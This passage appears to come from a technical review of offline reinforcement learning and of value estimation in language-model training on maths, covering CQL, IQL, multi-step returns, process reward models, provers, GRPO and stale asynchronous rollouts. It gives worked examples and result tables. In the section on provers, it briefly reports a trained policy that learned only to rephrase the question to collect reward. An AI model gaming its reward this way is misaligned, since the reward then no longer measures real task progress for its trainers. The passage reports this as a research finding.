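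The penalty is largest for good actions that are rare in the data. If an expert's action makes up half the records in a state, a policy that always takes it has a penalty of c. If adding random data reduces that share to 10%, the penalty rises to 9c. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's scores on two robots fell as the share of random data in such a mixture increased. Choosing c is difficult without testing policies in the environment, and the guarantee doesn't cover how the policy will act in states outside the data.

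### Building targets from recorded actions only

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) trains separate networks for action values and state values to keep unrecorded actions out of its targets. The target for Q(s,a) is r + γV(s′), which contains no next action, so unrecorded actions can affect it only through how the learner estimates V.

Training V on the average value of the recorded actions would give β's state values, as a one-step method does. IQL uses an expectile instead, an average that gives more weight to high values. For each recorded action, let u = Q(s,a) − V(s). The loss is

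τu² if u is positive, and (1 − τ)u² if u is negative.

With τ = 0.5, actions better and worse than V count equally, and V is the ordinary average of their values. With τ = 0.9, an action better than V has nine times the weight of an action equally far below it, which pulls V upwards. *Expert or not?* (2025) describes the result as an estimate of the value of the best actions.

At D, β takes y (worth 10) in 20% of the records and x (worth 0) in the rest. The fitted V balances the weighted errors above and below it, so τ × 0.2 × (10 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.8 × V.

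| τ | Estimated state value of D | Target for the door | Better action at S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | safe |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.3 | safe |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | door |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 8.7 | door |

The door's value exceeds that of "safe" once τ is above about 0.83. Raising τ moves the values from β's towards those of the best recorded actions, and the calculation never uses z. But when τ is close to 1, a few high estimates determine V, so errors in those estimates matter more.

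Q averages over chance events, and V then gives more weight to the better actions. If a single network applied the expectile directly to observed outcomes, it would treat lucky outcomes as the result of better actions. For example, a lottery ticket with a 10% chance of paying 10 is worth 1 on average, but with τ = 0.9 the expectile of its outcomes is 5. Wibault, Goldie and colleagues (2026) used a version without action values for part of their method in *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, and they acknowledge that it is too optimistic in random environments.

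After learning the values, IQL trains a policy by behaviour cloning that weights each recorded action by exp(η(Q(s,a) − V(s))). At D, with η = 0.5, y gets about 148 times the weight of x, so the policy picks y about 97% of the time.

IQL trains its critic independently of the policy that the agent eventually uses. This keeps the policy's unrecorded actions out of the critic's targets, but the policy, which is trained by cloning, can still produce such actions, and it may also reach states where the data contains no actions to imitate.

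### Bootstrapping less often

All these methods still pass values back one step at a time, so small errors can add up over a long task even when every action is well covered. An n-step return reduces the number of times this happens by using n recorded rewards before an estimate:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ,aₙ), with aₙ drawn from π.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these accumulated errors matter on four of the hardest tasks in OGBench, a collection of simulated robot problems. In one task, a robot arm must move eight cubes into place. Two others are "Lights Out" puzzles, solved by pressing 20 or 24 buttons. In the fourth, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. The agent learns from recordings of scripted, aimless behaviour to reach any given goal.

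The datasets contained between one million and one billion transitions, up to 1,000 times the usual size. Park and colleagues also made the problem easier by giving the agent exact positions instead of camera images and by removing goals that might require generalising beyond the data. The same kind of data was enough for simpler versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, so poor coverage was unlikely to explain the failures.

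They tested behaviour cloning, IQL, SAC+BC (a close relative of TD3+BC) and contrastive reinforcement learning, which learns β's values without bootstrapping. None solved all four tasks, and all failed completely on the eight-cube task, even with a billion transitions. On the other tasks, success rates often levelled off far below 100%. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but did not solve the problem, and neither did longer training, larger batches or various other changes.

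#### The combination lock

Park and colleagues built a simulated combination lock to isolate the effect of bootstrapping. Its states form a line, and each state has two actions. The correct action moves the agent forward one state, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of -1 at every step until it reaches the end.

One experiment compared ordinary deep Q-learning, which uses one-step returns, with a version that used 64-step returns, on combination-lock tasks with 256 to 4,096 states. As the locks got longer, the one-step version's performance fell faster. Both versions' estimates matched their training targets about equally well, but the one-step version's estimates were much further from the true values. These errors grew with distance from the end of the lock, as expected if they accumulate.

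Suppose each bootstrap adds an error of 0.01. Over 4,096 states, one-step targets accumulate an error of about 41, while 64-step targets need 64 bootstraps and accumulate about 0.64. In the first state, a wrong action adds only one step, so a small difference between the errors in the value estimates for the right and wrong actions could reverse the choice. Tuning the network size and learning rate gave little or no improvement.

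#### Shorter horizons on the robot tasks

Adding n-step returns to SAC+BC, with no other change to the network or objective, substantially improved results on many of the robot tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on a different set of tasks, including the eight-cube task. The upper level chooses a subgoal a fixed number of steps ahead, and the lower level chooses actions to reach it.

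Park and colleagues combined both ideas in a method called SHARSA. A cloned policy proposes several subgoals, a value function selects the best one, and another cloned policy chooses actions to reach it. Only SHARSA and a variant of it made real progress on all four tasks, although neither mastered them all.

SHARSA learns its value function with SARSA, so it estimates the value of a subgoal if β chooses the later subgoals. This makes SHARSA a one-step method at the level of subgoals. Using IQL's values instead did not improve the results. With fewer choices between the start and the goal, β's values may be good enough to guide the policy even though it no longer follows β.

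### When recorded returns contain old choices

An n-step return exchanges one error for another. π chooses only the last action, aₙ, and β chose the actions between the first and the last. In the door example, a two-step return runs from S to the end of the episode, so its average for the door is 1.8 whatever π would do at D. This return excludes the overestimate of z, but also the improvement from picking y. More data from β would only make the estimate of 1.8 more precise.

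Recorded returns help when β's later choices are good but do harm when those choices are poor. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (Chung, Lee and Oh, 2026) reports an example from a set of OGBench tasks in which a robot handles several household objects. With standard data, a comparison method that used a weighted average of recorded returns of different lengths succeeded 76% of the time, while a method that bootstrapped after every step succeeded 40% of the time. With noisy data, their success rates were 6% and 27%, respectively.

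Retrace, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses recorded rewards only as far as the recorded actions suit the new policy. It starts from the one-step target and adds corrections from later steps. Before using each further step, it multiplies the correction by

λ × min(1, π(a|s)/β(a|s)),

where a is the recorded action and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. If π would never take a, the factor is zero and the rest of the recording has no effect.

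Suppose π always picks y, but the current estimate for y is 6 instead of 10. The one-step target for the door is 5.4. If the recording continues with x, Retrace leaves this target unchanged. If it continues with y, Retrace adds 0.9 × λ × (10 − 6), which raises the target to 9 when λ = 1.

Repeated updates with Retrace converge to π's values rather than a mixture of π's and β's. But if π picks z, no recording matches, so the target is still 10.8. Retrace also needs β's probabilities, which the learner usually has to estimate. If π differs greatly from β, Retrace uses only the first step or two of most recordings, so little of the benefit remains.

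Peng's Q(λ), from 1994, makes no such correction. It averages returns of every length, giving weight (1 − λ)λⁿ⁻¹ to the n-step return. When β is fixed, its estimates approach the values of a mixed policy that, at every later step, follows β with probability λ and π otherwise. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) uses this fact.

| λ | Chance that the mixed policy picks y at D | Value of the door |
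|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.0 |
| 0.25 | 80% | 7.2 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 5.4 |
| 0.75 | 40% | 3.6 |

The bias is therefore predictable, and λ controls it. Mixing also reduces the effect of overestimates. If π picks z and z's estimate stays at 12, setting λ = 0.5 gives the door a value of 0.9 × (0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 2) = 6.3 instead of 10.8. This is still too high, so Kim and Oh add CQL's penalty. A weaker penalty is enough because the mixture already stays closer to β.

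Kim and Oh tried the same penalty with other multi-step returns on the running tasks. Uncorrected n-step returns and Retrace learned faster during the first 200,000 updates, but then their performance fell. Peng's Q(λ) remained stable. They attribute Retrace's decline to the difficulty of estimating β. They also prove that the mixed policy is at least as good as β if the penalty is strong enough to cover sampling error. The guarantee does not apply to π alone, and they acknowledge that one-step targets can be better when the data is poor.

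### Recomputing values when the policy changes

A value function can also take a description of the policy as an input, so that it estimates Q(s, a, description of π). Harb et al., Faccio et al., and Tang et al. proposed such methods in 2020. When the policy changes, the learner inputs the new policy's description instead of waiting for training to update the old estimate.

In the door example, the description could be the probability p of picking y at D, and the value of the door is 9p. If the data comes from policies with p = 20% and p = 40%, the training values are 1.8 and 3.6. Extending the line through these two points to p = 100% gives 9, the correct value.

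But if the agent must make two such choices in a row to earn the reward, the value is proportional to p², and a straight line through the same two points gives only 52% of the true value at p = 100%. The learner must now generalise to unfamiliar policies as well as unfamiliar actions. If all the data comes from a single β, the learner has no examples of how values change with the policy. The description also adds no information about z.

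Another method is to learn a model of the environment, as DreamerV3 does. Such a model does not go out of date when the policy changes. In the door example, the learner can use β's records to learn that the door leads to D and that y gives a reward of 10. It can then simulate the policy that picks y and get the value 9 immediately. But if the model predicts a reward of 12 for z, the learner will repeat the original mistake.

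Long simulations are also difficult because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious error, only about 37% of simulations get through 100 steps without one. Chung and colleagues avoid this chain of predictions with a universal horizon model, which directly predicts the state n steps ahead. The learner samples n, predicts that state, picks the current policy's action there, and uses the estimated reward and value of that action in the target. They cap n to avoid predicting very distant states.

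Unlike a one-step model, this model depends on the policy, because the state n steps ahead depends on the actions along the way. The learner therefore keeps retraining the model as the policy changes. This training also uses bootstrapping, in which the prediction n + 1 steps ahead of one state has to match the prediction n steps ahead of the next. To limit errors from unfamiliar actions, the learner uses the recorded next action 30% of the time.

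The table gives average success rates on 100 OGBench tasks for five ways of training the critic. The actor was trained the same way in each case.

| Source of the critic's targets | 50 standard tasks | 25 tasks with noisy data | 25 long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of recorded data | 35% | 23% | 5% |
| Recorded returns of many lengths | 52% | 23% | 13% |
| Simulation with a one-step model | 45% | 32% | 5% |
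| Direct prediction, no control over n | 48% | 38% | 16% |
| Universal horizon model | 55% | 39% | 22% |

On standard data, recorded returns did nearly as well as the new model. On noisy data, recorded returns did no better than one-step targets, while all three models helped. One would expect this if the errors come from β's later choices.

In the giant humanoid maze, however, the universal horizon model succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 46% for recorded returns. Chung and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of modelling a complicated body in a large space. They also note that where data is scarce, the model may make predictions that the data does not support.

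### Is value learning the main problem?

The main evidence against the emphasis on value learning comes from *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), by Seohong Park and others. They found that weighted behaviour cloning, which IQL normally uses, made poor use of the learned values. Training the actor to increase the critic's estimate, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions, worked substantially better. Suppose the recorded actions in some state are 0 and 0.4, and the critic correctly rates 0.5 highest. Weighted cloning can only shift its preference towards 0.4, but an actor that follows the critic can reach 0.5.

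They also found that policies often chose good actions in recorded states but bad ones in the states they reached during use. This is state shift, which most of the methods above address only indirectly. More accurate values for recorded states would not directly correct it.

A result from Wibault and colleagues supports the point about generalisation. They trained two-level policies in which the upper level passes a learned code for the next subgoal to the lower level. One version of the code grouped subgoals with similar values. The other grouped subgoals that required similar actions, so the agent could reuse the same skill in different places. Both versions used separate value functions for each level. Grouping by action instead of by value raised the success rate from 17% to 78% on a 16-button puzzle and from 11% to 49% in a giant humanoid maze, but made no difference in a giant maze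 for a four-legged robot.

Other evidence suggests that values remain a serious limitation. Chung and colleagues raised average success on the standard tasks from 35% to 55% by changing the critic while keeping the actor's training method the same. In the 2025 scaling study, Park and colleagues used more expressive policies and far more data than the 2024 study, to reduce the problems that the earlier study had identified. Accumulated value errors then became easier to see. Shortening the horizon for values and shortening it for the policy helped on different tasks, so neither problem explains all the failures.

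### The methods compared

| Method | How it reduces the error | Main cost | Shift that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Considers only actions that resemble recorded ones | Needs a good generative model of β | Rarely tried actions and unfamiliar states |
| TD3+BC | Penalises distance from recorded actions | May average incompatible actions | Steep overestimates and unfamiliar states |
| CQL | Lowers the values of the policy's unrecorded actions | Can undervalue good but rare actions | Unfamiliar states |
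| IQL | Uses only recorded actions in targets | Limited by the best recorded actions | The final policy's own actions and states |
| n-step returns | Bootstrap less often | Include β's later choices | Errors in the final estimate |
| Retrace | Discounts recordings that do not suit π | Needs β's probabilities | Untried actions, as with one-step targets |
| Peng's Q(λ) | Mixes β's later choices with π's | Biased towards β's values | A reduced effect from untried actions |
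| Policy as an input | Estimates values for many policies | Needs data from varied policies | Unfamiliar policies and actions |
| Learned model | Recomputes values for the current policy | Errors in long predictions | Simulated states and actions outside the data |

Several of the best results from 2026 combine these approaches. Kim and Oh combined Peng's Q(λ) with CQL's penalty and got the highest average score among the methods they compared on the running and AntMaze datasets. EPQ, the strongest earlier method on the running tasks, applies the penalty selectively, depending on how well the data covers the actions in a state.

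| Method | 15 running datasets | 6 AntMaze datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 49.6 | 20.0 |
| TD3+BC | 67.5 | 27.3 |
| CQL | 67.3 | 50.6 |
| IQL | 68.9 | 63.0 |
| EPQ | 79.6 | 54.4 |
| Peng's Q(λ) with CQL's penalty | 83.5 | 66.3 |

Some scores for earlier methods come from previous papers, so small differences are not reliable. The gain of about 16 points over CQL on the running datasets is much larger than the variation between training runs, but the lead over IQL on AntMaze is only about three points.

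On the 100 OGBench tasks, the universal horizon model succeeded about 43% of the time on average, compared with 37.5% for the next-best method that Chung and colleagues tested on every task. No method was best on every task. MAC, which uses a model to predict the result of several actions at once, solved 97% of the standard household-object tasks and 78% of the 16-button puzzles, compared with 43% and 11% for the universal horizon model. But MAC succeeded at most 2% of the time in the humanoid mazes, while the universal horizon model succeeded 95% of the time in the medium maze and 33% in the large one.

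## Values of reasoning steps when a language model keeps changing

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning on maths problems, the state is the problem plus the text so far, and the action is the next token or the next reasoning step. Each action adds to the text, so the only randomness comes from how the model samples its actions. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The value of a step is therefore the probability that the model reaches a correct answer after taking it.

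The model writes everything after a reasoning step, so the chance that the step leads to a correct answer changes as the model learns. Suppose a problem allows either a routine first step or a clever one that shortens the solution but requires difficult algebra. An early model usually gets the algebra wrong, while a later one has learned to do it.

| | Success after the routine step | Success after the clever step | Better step |
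|---|---|---|---|
| Early model | 40% | 10% | routine |
| Later model | 45% | 90% | clever |

Step labels made with the early model rank the two steps in the wrong order for the later model. If the later model chose between the steps using these labels, it would succeed 45% of the time instead of 90%. Like the value of 1.8 for the door, the labels were accurate for the policy that produced them but are now stale.

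Labels for whether each step is mathematically correct do not become outdated when the model changes, but they usually require human experts. A correct step may also be useless, for example if it only restates the question.

### Scoring steps by finishing the solution

A process reward model is a network that scores every step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the complete solution. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) trains a process reward model without human labels. A separate language model, the completer, finishes the solution eight times from each step. The soft label for a step is the proportion of these completions that reach the correct answer. The hard label is 1 if any of them reaches it and 0 otherwise.

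The soft label is a Monte Carlo estimate of the step's value under the completer's policy. The hard label loses much of this information. With the early model as completer, the routine step gets a hard label of 1 about 98% of the time and the clever step about 57%. With the later model, both steps get a 1 more than 99% of the time, which hides the difference between their values of 45% and 90%. Wang and colleagues still used hard labels, which were easier to train on, and found that soft labels made little difference to the scorer's performance.

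They used the scorer's outputs as rewards to train Mistral-7B with PPO. Its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when the rewards came from an outcome reward model. They also used both scorers to pick the best of 256 answers, before and after the step-by-step training, and compared the results with a majority vote. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems and on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

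| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH, before | MATH, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.9% | 87.4% | 35.1% | 42.3% |
| Outcome reward model | 86.2% | 87.6% | 36.4% | 41.3% |
| Step scorer | 87.1% | 88.4% | 37.3% | 41.1% |

On MATH, the step scorer went from 2.2 points ahead of the vote to 1.2 points behind. On GSM8K, its lead shrank from 3.2 points to 1.0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was not good enough to supervise the stronger policy.

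Stale step values cannot fully explain the decline, because the outcome reward model also did worse, and whether a finished solution is correct does not depend on the future policy. Both scorers also had to score solutions that differed from their training data, so some of the decline probably comes from distribution shift in the text itself.

### Measuring progress with another policy

A step's value depends partly on how likely the partial solution was to succeed before that step. Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, while a step in another partial solution raises it from 30% to 50%. A search that keeps the step with the higher value would keep the first one, even though it made success less likely.

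Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, therefore reward the change in the chance of success, which is the step's advantage. But they don't measure it under the policy they are training, π. Standard policy-gradient training already uses π's advantages, so adding them again would not change the direction of the update. They instead measure progress under a separate policy, the prover μ, and score each step by

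Q^π(s,a) + αA^μ(s,a),

where α sets the weight on the prover's opinion.

To be useful, a prover must have advantages that differ clearly between the steps that π writes, and its ranking of those steps must not conflict too much with π's own. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement that rises with the variance of the prover's advantages and falls as the two rankings diverge. The proof assumes exact values and a policy stored in a table.

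A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds after almost any step, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones. Rewarding steps by a strong prover's values instead of its advantages can be worse. In one experiment, the policy learned only to rephrase the question, which was rewarded because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

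One way to make a prover is to let a model write K completions and keep the best. If each completion succeeds with probability p, and the selection always finds a correct answer when there is one, the prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. The table shows this probability for the early model.

| Completions, K | Success after the routine step | Success after the clever step | Difference |
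|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% | 30 points |
| 4 | 87% | 34% | 53 points |
| 32 | 100% | 97% | 3 points |

The steps are easiest to tell apart with K = 4 completions, but the clever step doesn't look better at any K. If the later model were the prover, it would rank the clever step first. But the early model succeeds only 10% of the time after that step, so at that stage the prover's ranking would conflict with the policy's own results.

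Setlur and colleagues tested provers on MATH with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. In a search that repeatedly extends the most promising partial solutions, K = 4 worked best for the smallest model. The 27-billion model did better with the 9-billion model as its prover than with itself. The search was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete answers with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, adding progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples.

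The provers in the reinforcement learning experiments were fixed, and they still helped even though the policy overtook them within a few updates. A fixed prover's values cannot become stale, because the prover never changes, but they may become less relevant to the policy in training. If the early model remained the prover, it would always score the clever step 30 points below the routine one. The later model's own success rate is 45 points higher after the clever step, so the clever step would still have the higher combined score if α were below 1.5. Setlur and colleagues expect that updating the prover during training would help further, but they did not test this.

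### Learned critics and fresh completions

PPO usually trains a critic alongside the language model to estimate the chance of success at each point. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) compared such a critic's estimates with the results of fresh completions by the current policy. Fresh completions are easy to generate with text because the model can continue from any partial solution, whereas most other environments can restart only from the beginning.

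One experiment compared a critic's value estimates with estimates from nine fresh completions. At intervals during training, it sampled five possible next steps from the same partial solution and tested whether each method gave the highest value to the best one, using 256 completions from each step as the reference. For most of the training, the critic identified the best step little more often than the 20% expected by chance. The estimates from nine completions identified it far more often.

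The critic explained between 70% and 90% of the variation in returns. This is a standard measure of a critic's quality, and the result suggests that the critic was well trained, but a critic could score this high by recognising which problems are easy, without being able to rank the steps within a solution.

The critic's errors were larger towards the end of solutions. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that it had memorised common openings and generalised poorly to the more varied text that followed, so this experiment does not show that the critic failed because the policy kept changing. Fresh completions avoid both poor generalisation and outdated values, because they involve no learned estimate and always come from the current policy. However, they give noisy estimates. With nine completions, the standard error can be as high as 17 percentage points, so they can usually distinguish a 45%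 chance of success from a 90% chance, but not from a 50% chance.

VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with these completions. Each round of training took up to twice as long as with PPO for a model with 7 billion parameters, and up to five times as long for one with 1.1 billion. But the better estimates made each update more effective. VinePPO reached PPO's best accuracy in about two-thirds of the time for the larger model and a third of the time for the smaller one. It also saved the 112 GB of memory that the larger model's critic would have used.

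### Updating the scorer during training

Completing every step many times is expensive, so another option is to keep a learned scorer and retrain it as the policy changes. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, do this with a method called PRIME. The scorer is itself a language model, and each token's reward is a constant times

log(probability under the scorer / probability under a fixed reference model).

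Adding up these rewards gives a score for the whole answer. Training raises the score of correct answers and lowers that of incorrect ones, so the scorer indirectly learns which tokens tend to lead to success. The scorer needs no step labels, so it can learn from the same graded answers as the policy.

Cui and colleagues compared a fixed scorer with scorers they updated throughout training. The fixed scorer had learned from 500,000 additional answers and was accurate at first, but its accuracy gradually fell as the policy changed, while the updated scorers became more accurate. The best results came from a scorer that started as a copy of the policy's initial model and learned only from the policy's answers.

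Accuracy here measures how well the fixed scorer tells correct complete answers from incorrect ones, so it does not measure step values directly. The scorer became worse at judging the new policy's answers, as the reward models did in the Math-Shepherd experiment.

PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps as training with outcome rewards alone. Each step took longer (680 seconds instead of 531), but training was still about twice as fast overall. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adapts the idea to agents that act over several turns. Its scorer compares each action's probability with that under the previous policy instead of under a fixed reference model.

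### Learning from fresh answers without a critic

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeekMath introduced in 2024, uses neither a critic nor a step scorer. The current model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each of the others about −0.6. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage.

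Training on complete answers written by the current model avoids much of the staleness problem. The reward reflects the model's present skill at the later steps, and no stored value can go out of date. There is also no bootstrapping, so overestimating the value of a continuation cannot affect the training target. After the update, the model writes new answers.

Newly sampled answers still measure only the model's current ability. If the early model chooses the two steps equally often, it succeeds 25% of the time on average. The clever step's success rate is 15 points below that average, so GRPO correctly makes the step less likely. Suppose that when the model has learned the algebra, it takes the clever step in only 1% of its answers. A group of 16 answers then has only a 15% chance of including that step, so GRPO may be slow to make it more likely again, even though it is now the better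 choice.

GRPO also has to generate several complete answers for every problem, often thousands of tokens each, and gets only one reward per answer. That reward doesn't identify which step caused a success or failure, so GRPO needs many answers to average out the effect of the other steps. Cui and colleagues report that a similar method without a critic spent 282 of the 531 seconds in each training step generating answers. Some hardware may also sit idle until the longest answer is finished.

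### Answers from an older model

Asynchronous training removes this wait. Some processors generate answers continuously, receiving new weights periodically, while others update the policy. The policy may therefore change several times between the start of an answer and its use in training, which makes the answer a "stale rollout".

GRPO normally adjusts for the difference by multiplying each token's advantage by

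probability of the token under the current model / probability under the model that wrote it,

with PPO's clipping to limit the effect. This ratio corrects for how often the current model would choose that token at that point. But it leaves the measured return unchanged, and the old model wrote the rest of the answer.

Suppose the later model is learning from answers the early model wrote, and is twice as likely to choose the clever step. The ratio for that step is then 2, which doubles the weight of every answer that contains it. But only 10% of those answers are correct, so the step still appears to have a value of 10% instead of 90%.

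Correcting the return also requires the probability ratios for the continuation, as in importance sampling. Suppose there are only two ways to continue, a right one with return 1 and a wrong one with return 0. The early model chooses the right one 10% of the time and the later model 90% of the time, so the ratios are 9 for the right one and 1/9 for the wrong one. The weighted average is 0.1 × 9 × 1 + 0.9 × (1/9) × 0 = 0.9, which is the later model's expected return.

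Real answers have far more tokens, so the products of these ratios can become enormous and a few answers can dominate an update. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Ten answers with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one of them has a weight of 9 and the others each have a weight of 1/9, the effective sample size is only about 1.2.

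Between the two extremes, *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) bases its correction on ratios that compare how likely the current and old models were to write the text before each token. These ratios indicate whether the current model would have reached that point, but they don't correct for what the old model wrote afterwards. In the paper's most off-policy test, the method scored 1.4 points higher on average than a strong alternative.

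### How much delay training tolerates

Very short delays seem to do little harm. In *DORA* (2026), answers from a model one version old were correct 55.6% of the time, compared with 58.9% for answers from the current version. The gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Harder problems need longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when an update arrives. However, this comparison does not test whether the older answers' returns give the right values for the new model.

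*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) warns that discarding the oldest answers can remove too many hard problems. The study separates the time the model spends writing an answer from the time the finished answer waits to be used. Only the waiting time can be cut without favouring short answers.

Ordinary GRPO becomes less stable with longer delays. *BAPO* (2025) found that as the delay grew, clipping affected more tokens and the model's answers lost variety faster. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 removed much of the useful information in old answers. A range of 0 to 5 restored fast early learning, but training could later collapse.

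The study traced the collapse to tokens in unsuccessful answers that the current model was already much less likely to produce than the old model was. The usual lower limit of 0.8 stops training from making these tokens even less likely, but a limit of 0 does not. The most harmful updates came from the text after these tokens, which the old model wrote from a point the current model would rarely reach.

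Several corrections reduce the influence of such data. *Stale but Stable* (2026) tightens the clipping limit only for tokens whose probabilities have changed unusually far, so ordinary tokens still contribute fully. Huang and colleagues scale the learning rate with the square root of the effective sample size. If ten answers have an effective sample size of 1.2, the learning rate falls to about 35% of normal. They also subtract a baseline from the rewards, chosen to reduce the noise from heavily weighted answers. *GAC* (2026) controls the alignment of the gradients.

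| Source | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 2 updates | Their method matched the best accuracy of synchronous training in 42 hours instead of 105 |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 updates | Training collapsed with whole-answer weights capped at 8 |
| *GAC* | 16 updates | 53.7% accuracy with its method and 53.8% without delay; other corrections were 4–5 points lower |
| *GAC* | 32 updates | Ordinary GRPO collapsed, but its method remained stable |
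| Huang and colleagues | Up to 128 updates | Their method remained stable |

These results come from different models and tasks, so they do not give a general limit. They also do not show how much of the harm came from old continuations and how much from noisy weights or unsuitable clipping. The large speed-up came with a delay of only two updates, on a task where the model used tools over many turns, so stability at 128 updates does not imply a similar speed-up.

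The number of updates also doesn't fully measure delay, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in each update. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the number of updates between synchronisations, when the model copies that generate text receive the latest weights. In two small Llama models, the highest stable learning rate was roughly inversely proportional to the number of updates between synchronisations. Synchronising every 16 updates instead of every four would therefore reduce the highest stable learning rate to about a quarter of its value.

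Song and colleagues also found that a lower learning rate can postpone a collapse without preventing it. Among the runs that collapsed, the number of updates before the collapse was roughly inversely proportional to the learning rate. If a run fails after 200 updates, halving the rate may only delay the failure until about update 400. They therefore recommend testing settings for the full length of the planned training run, since rewards can rise for a long time before an unstable run fails.
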